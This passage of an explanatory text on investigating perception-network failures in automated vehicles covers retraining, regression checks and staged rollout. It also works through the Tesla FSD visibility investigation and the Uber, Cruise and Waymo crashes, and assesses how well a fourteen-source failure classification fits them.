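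3. Find the triggering condition. They change one detail at a time, for example by removing the glare from the image, and run the network again.
4. Measure the functional insufficiency. One missed car in glare could be bad luck, so they test the network on a few hundred similar scenes.
5. Look for the source in the training images, the labels, the specification and the design records. If they suspect a shortage of glare images, they can train a copy of the network with more of them and see whether the weakness shrinks.
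6. Find out why the tests before release did not reveal the weakness. The answer is often a second source.

Outsiders can rarely get past step 3 because the later steps need the developer's data. Published investigations therefore tend to establish what the car did but leave readers to infer the source of the failure.

### Replacing the old network

A retrained network can fix one weakness and introduce another. Suppose the old and new networks process images of the same 10,000 pedestrians. The old one misses 300 and the new one misses 250. The new network finds 150 people the old one missed, but misses 100 the old one found. Engineers call these 100 cases regressions.

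The difference of 50 has a standard deviation of about √(150 + 100) ≈ 16, so the improvement is probably not due to chance. But if 40 of the 100 regressions involve children, the team should not release the new network. The team also has to review the regressions by group and condition, and repeat the tests of calibration, robustness and speed on the compressed version that will run in the car.

The team should also test whether retraining fixed the failure that prompted it, using new recordings of similar situations. The original recording is probably in the training set, so success on it is only weak evidence of a fix.

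The new network can then run in "shadow mode", where it processes live images in customers' cars without controlling anything. Engineers review the moments when it disagrees with the old network. Shadow mode cannot show how the new network would handle the consequences of its own decisions, because the old one still controls the car.

Finally, the developer can release the update to a small part of the fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive 50 km a day, they cover three million kilometres in six days. If no serious event occurs over that distance, the rule of three suggests a rate below one per million kilometres. But a six-day release in June provides no evidence about how the system performs in snow. The developer should keep the old version ready so that it can reverse the update.

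### Tesla: cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating it since October 2024, at first because of four crashes in poor visibility.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the paper that opened this stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the agency has not published how far the cars drove with FSD in reduced visibility.

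#### What the regulator has found so far

Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021. It then introduced a degradation detection system, intended to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

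The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, although NHTSA does not give a reason for the update. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation in a second paper with the same date and title, where it notes that Tesla has publicly said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare. The agency did not know which cars had received the update, or when.

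Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. These labels describe crash records, so the problem is a weakness in field monitoring and not evidence that the training data was mislabelled.

#### What the regulator still wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows which explanations the agency is considering. NHTSA asks how many images of fog, glare and dust the training, validation and test sets contained for two versions of the detection software. It also asks for the number of correct and false alarms, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking.

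NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. If recognition takes two seconds, the alert one more and the driver's reaction another two, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres before the driver responds.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what studies it conducted of their effect on drivers. It also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a metric that appears often in the company's internal documents.

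The letter confirms press reports about an internal document on radar titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and requests all related messages, tests and reports. The letter does not reveal the document's contents, and the title alone does not establish what Tesla knew.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and false braking. The case still appears to be open, with no recall so far.

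#### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla argues that adding a second kind of sensor can make a car less safe. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lidar (a laser scanner) and radar cause "sensor contention", as Teslarati reported. If they disagree with the cameras, Musk asked, "which one wins?" According to Teslarati, Musk had earlier said that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. According to Tesla's *Vehicle Safety*, part of its 2021 impact report, automatic braking for pedestrians performed over 45% better with cameras alone than with cameras and radar.

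Contention between sensors is a design problem. Suppose the camera falsely reports an obstacle once in 1,000 km and the radar does so five times. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will brake unnecessarily about six times in 1,000 km. Requiring both sensors to agree avoids most of this unnecessary braking, but the car then misses every obstacle that either sensor misses.

Radar helps more in fog. If the camera misses half of the vehicles ahead, the radar misses 5%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 2.5% of the vehicles. A car could give more weight to the radar when its cameras are impaired, but it would have to detect the impairment, and NHTSA doubts that the present system can. Tesla's pedestrian figure does not resolve this doubt, because it is a single overall result with no separate values for glare, fog or dust.

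Competitors draw the opposite conclusion. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that a Waymo executive considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions". Musk claimed that Waymo's cars cannot drive on highways and cited this as evidence of contention between sensors, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel.

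InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that several engineers warned against the change before Tesla announced it. NHTSA's papers do not confirm this press account.

#### Assigning the findings

The table applies the fourteen sources and the responsibility table to the Tesla case. NHTSA has not yet decided whether a defect exists, so the findings are provisional.

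| Finding | How firm it is | Source it points to | Accountable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD lost or never detected vehicles ahead in poor visibility | NHTSA's reading of Tesla's answers | Brittleness, or insufficient coverage of the ODD | ML, or system |
| Warnings came late or not at all | NHTSA's reading of the crashes | Uncertainty quantification challenges | ML |
| The data held too few images of fog, glare and dust | Only a question so far | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | System |
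| Tests did not reveal the late warnings before release | Inferred from the crashes | Unknown predictions for rare cases, or safety-agnostic evaluation | V&V, or safety |
| Tesla could not identify all relevant crashes | Tesla's own statement | None; closest is distribution shift over time | Safety |
| Tesla removed radar | Established, but its effect on the crashes is not | None | System |
| The alert lost its chime | Established, but its effect is not | None | None of the five |

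Glare may not be rare, since NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust relatively common. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness from this category because wipers and headlights can deal with them. If the test data contained few images with glare, fog or dust, the developers overlooked a foreseeable part of the ODD.

### Uber: a pedestrian outside the crosswalk

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, published in 2019, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The system switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", losing her track each time. The board found that it never identified her as a pedestrian, although some accounts say it did just before impact.

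Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This points to misalignment of intention, specification and implementation, for which the system lead is accountable. The changing classifications suggest brittleness, for which the ML lead is accountable, but this is an inference because the board did not examine the network's training. Discarding the track was a decision about the tracking software, which is outside the network.

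Planning made the outcome worse. When the system recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The car was travelling at about 69 km/h, or 19.2 m/s, so Herzberg was 23 metres away. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the speed at impact would have been

√(19.2² − 2 · 7 · 23) ≈ 7 m/s

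or about 25 km/h. The actual speed was about 63 km/h. The calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force, so the real benefit would have been smaller.

The operator had been looking at a phone, and the board named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The board also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager at the time, so nobody held the role responsible for questioning the one-second delay (see the responsibility table).

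Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which classified Herzberg correctly about 4.5 seconds before the time of impact. The revision therefore probably addressed the causes of this crash, but a single recording cannot show how the software would handle other people crossing elsewhere.

### Cruise: a person under the car

In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

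Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published it in January 2024, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the system misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after such an impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the system did not classify or track them as part of a person.

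The source that best matches this failure is unknown predictions for rare cases, which suggests that the V&V lead is responsible. The published review does not establish that the training data lacked people lying partly under a car. The system lead shares responsibility, because the specification let the car move after a collision without confirming that nobody was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change that behaviour. A rule that keeps the car stationary protects the person even if the network still fails to detect them, so it works without finding the source in the network.

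Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise informed the authorities, who did not clearly learn at first that the car had dragged the woman. It blamed this failure on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. None of the fourteen sources describes the failure, although it delayed the outside scrutiny that field monitoring is supposed to support.

### Waymo: a pole with a low damage score

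In May 2024 an empty Waymo car equipped with cameras, lidar and radar drove into a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled its 672 vehicles in June.

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA lists three conditions that had to coincide for the car to hit the pole: the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the planned path led through the pole. The score estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do. A car needs such an estimate so that it does not stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

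This is a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because the wrong score caused a collision only in combination with a gap in the map. Waymo corrected both. The report does not include the reason for the wrong score. The data may have included few poles in the roadway, which would be insufficient coverage, and the system lead would be accountable. Annotators may have rated the poles badly, in which case the data lead would be accountable. Or developers may have tuned the score to reduce false braking without testing it on thin, solid objects, which would be safety-agnostic evaluation, and the safety lead would be accountable.

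### How well the classification fits these cases

Each of the four cases contains a perception error that fits at least one of the fourteen sources. This supports the list less than it may seem to, because entries as broad as "insufficient coverage of the ODD" fit almost any failure in hindsight. A harder test is whether a team that worked through the list before release would have found the problem. The team very probably would have thought of pedestrians outside crosswalks and glare, since both are obvious things to ask about a road. The pole is less certain, and a person trapped under the car is the hardest to foresee because the list deals mainly with images and datasets.

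The classification has no entry for the choice of sensors. A team that removes the radar must repeat its analysis, but the list does not include the question of whether to remove it. The Uber crash also shows that more sensors are not enough, because the car detected Herzberg in good time and the errors came afterwards.

The list also omits driver supervision, and its assumption of proper use is doubtful for FSD. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits, and asks Tesla about 15 public statements, including Musk's that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In an email sent after August 2025, Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, objected to a function that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers. In an analysis of Tesla's older Autopilot, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car struck a vehicle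 or obstacle in its path, and noted that the results are often severe when neither the system nor the driver reacts.

The scheme also excludes planning errors and safety culture, although they determined how bad the outcome was in Tempe and San Francisco. The roles are of limited use if someone more senior can overrule the accountable lead, as the press account of Tesla's radar decision alleges.

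Pressure to avoid false alarms recurs across the cases. Uber delayed braking to avoid them, a damage score exists to manage them, and Musk's argument about contention is partly about them. NHTSA is asking whether Tesla gave up correct detections to reduce false alarms. The fourteen sources cover this pressure only indirectly, under evaluation that ignores safety. A team could add it as a separate entry and require anyone who suppresses a false alarm to measure how many real hazards the change hides.

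An incident form based on the fourteen sources should therefore also have fields for the sensor set, the planner's response, the state of the driver or operator, and management's decisions. Investigators should fill these in even when they have found a perception error. In the Uber case, an investigation that stopped at the misclassification would have led to more training images of people with bicycles but left the one-second delay in place.
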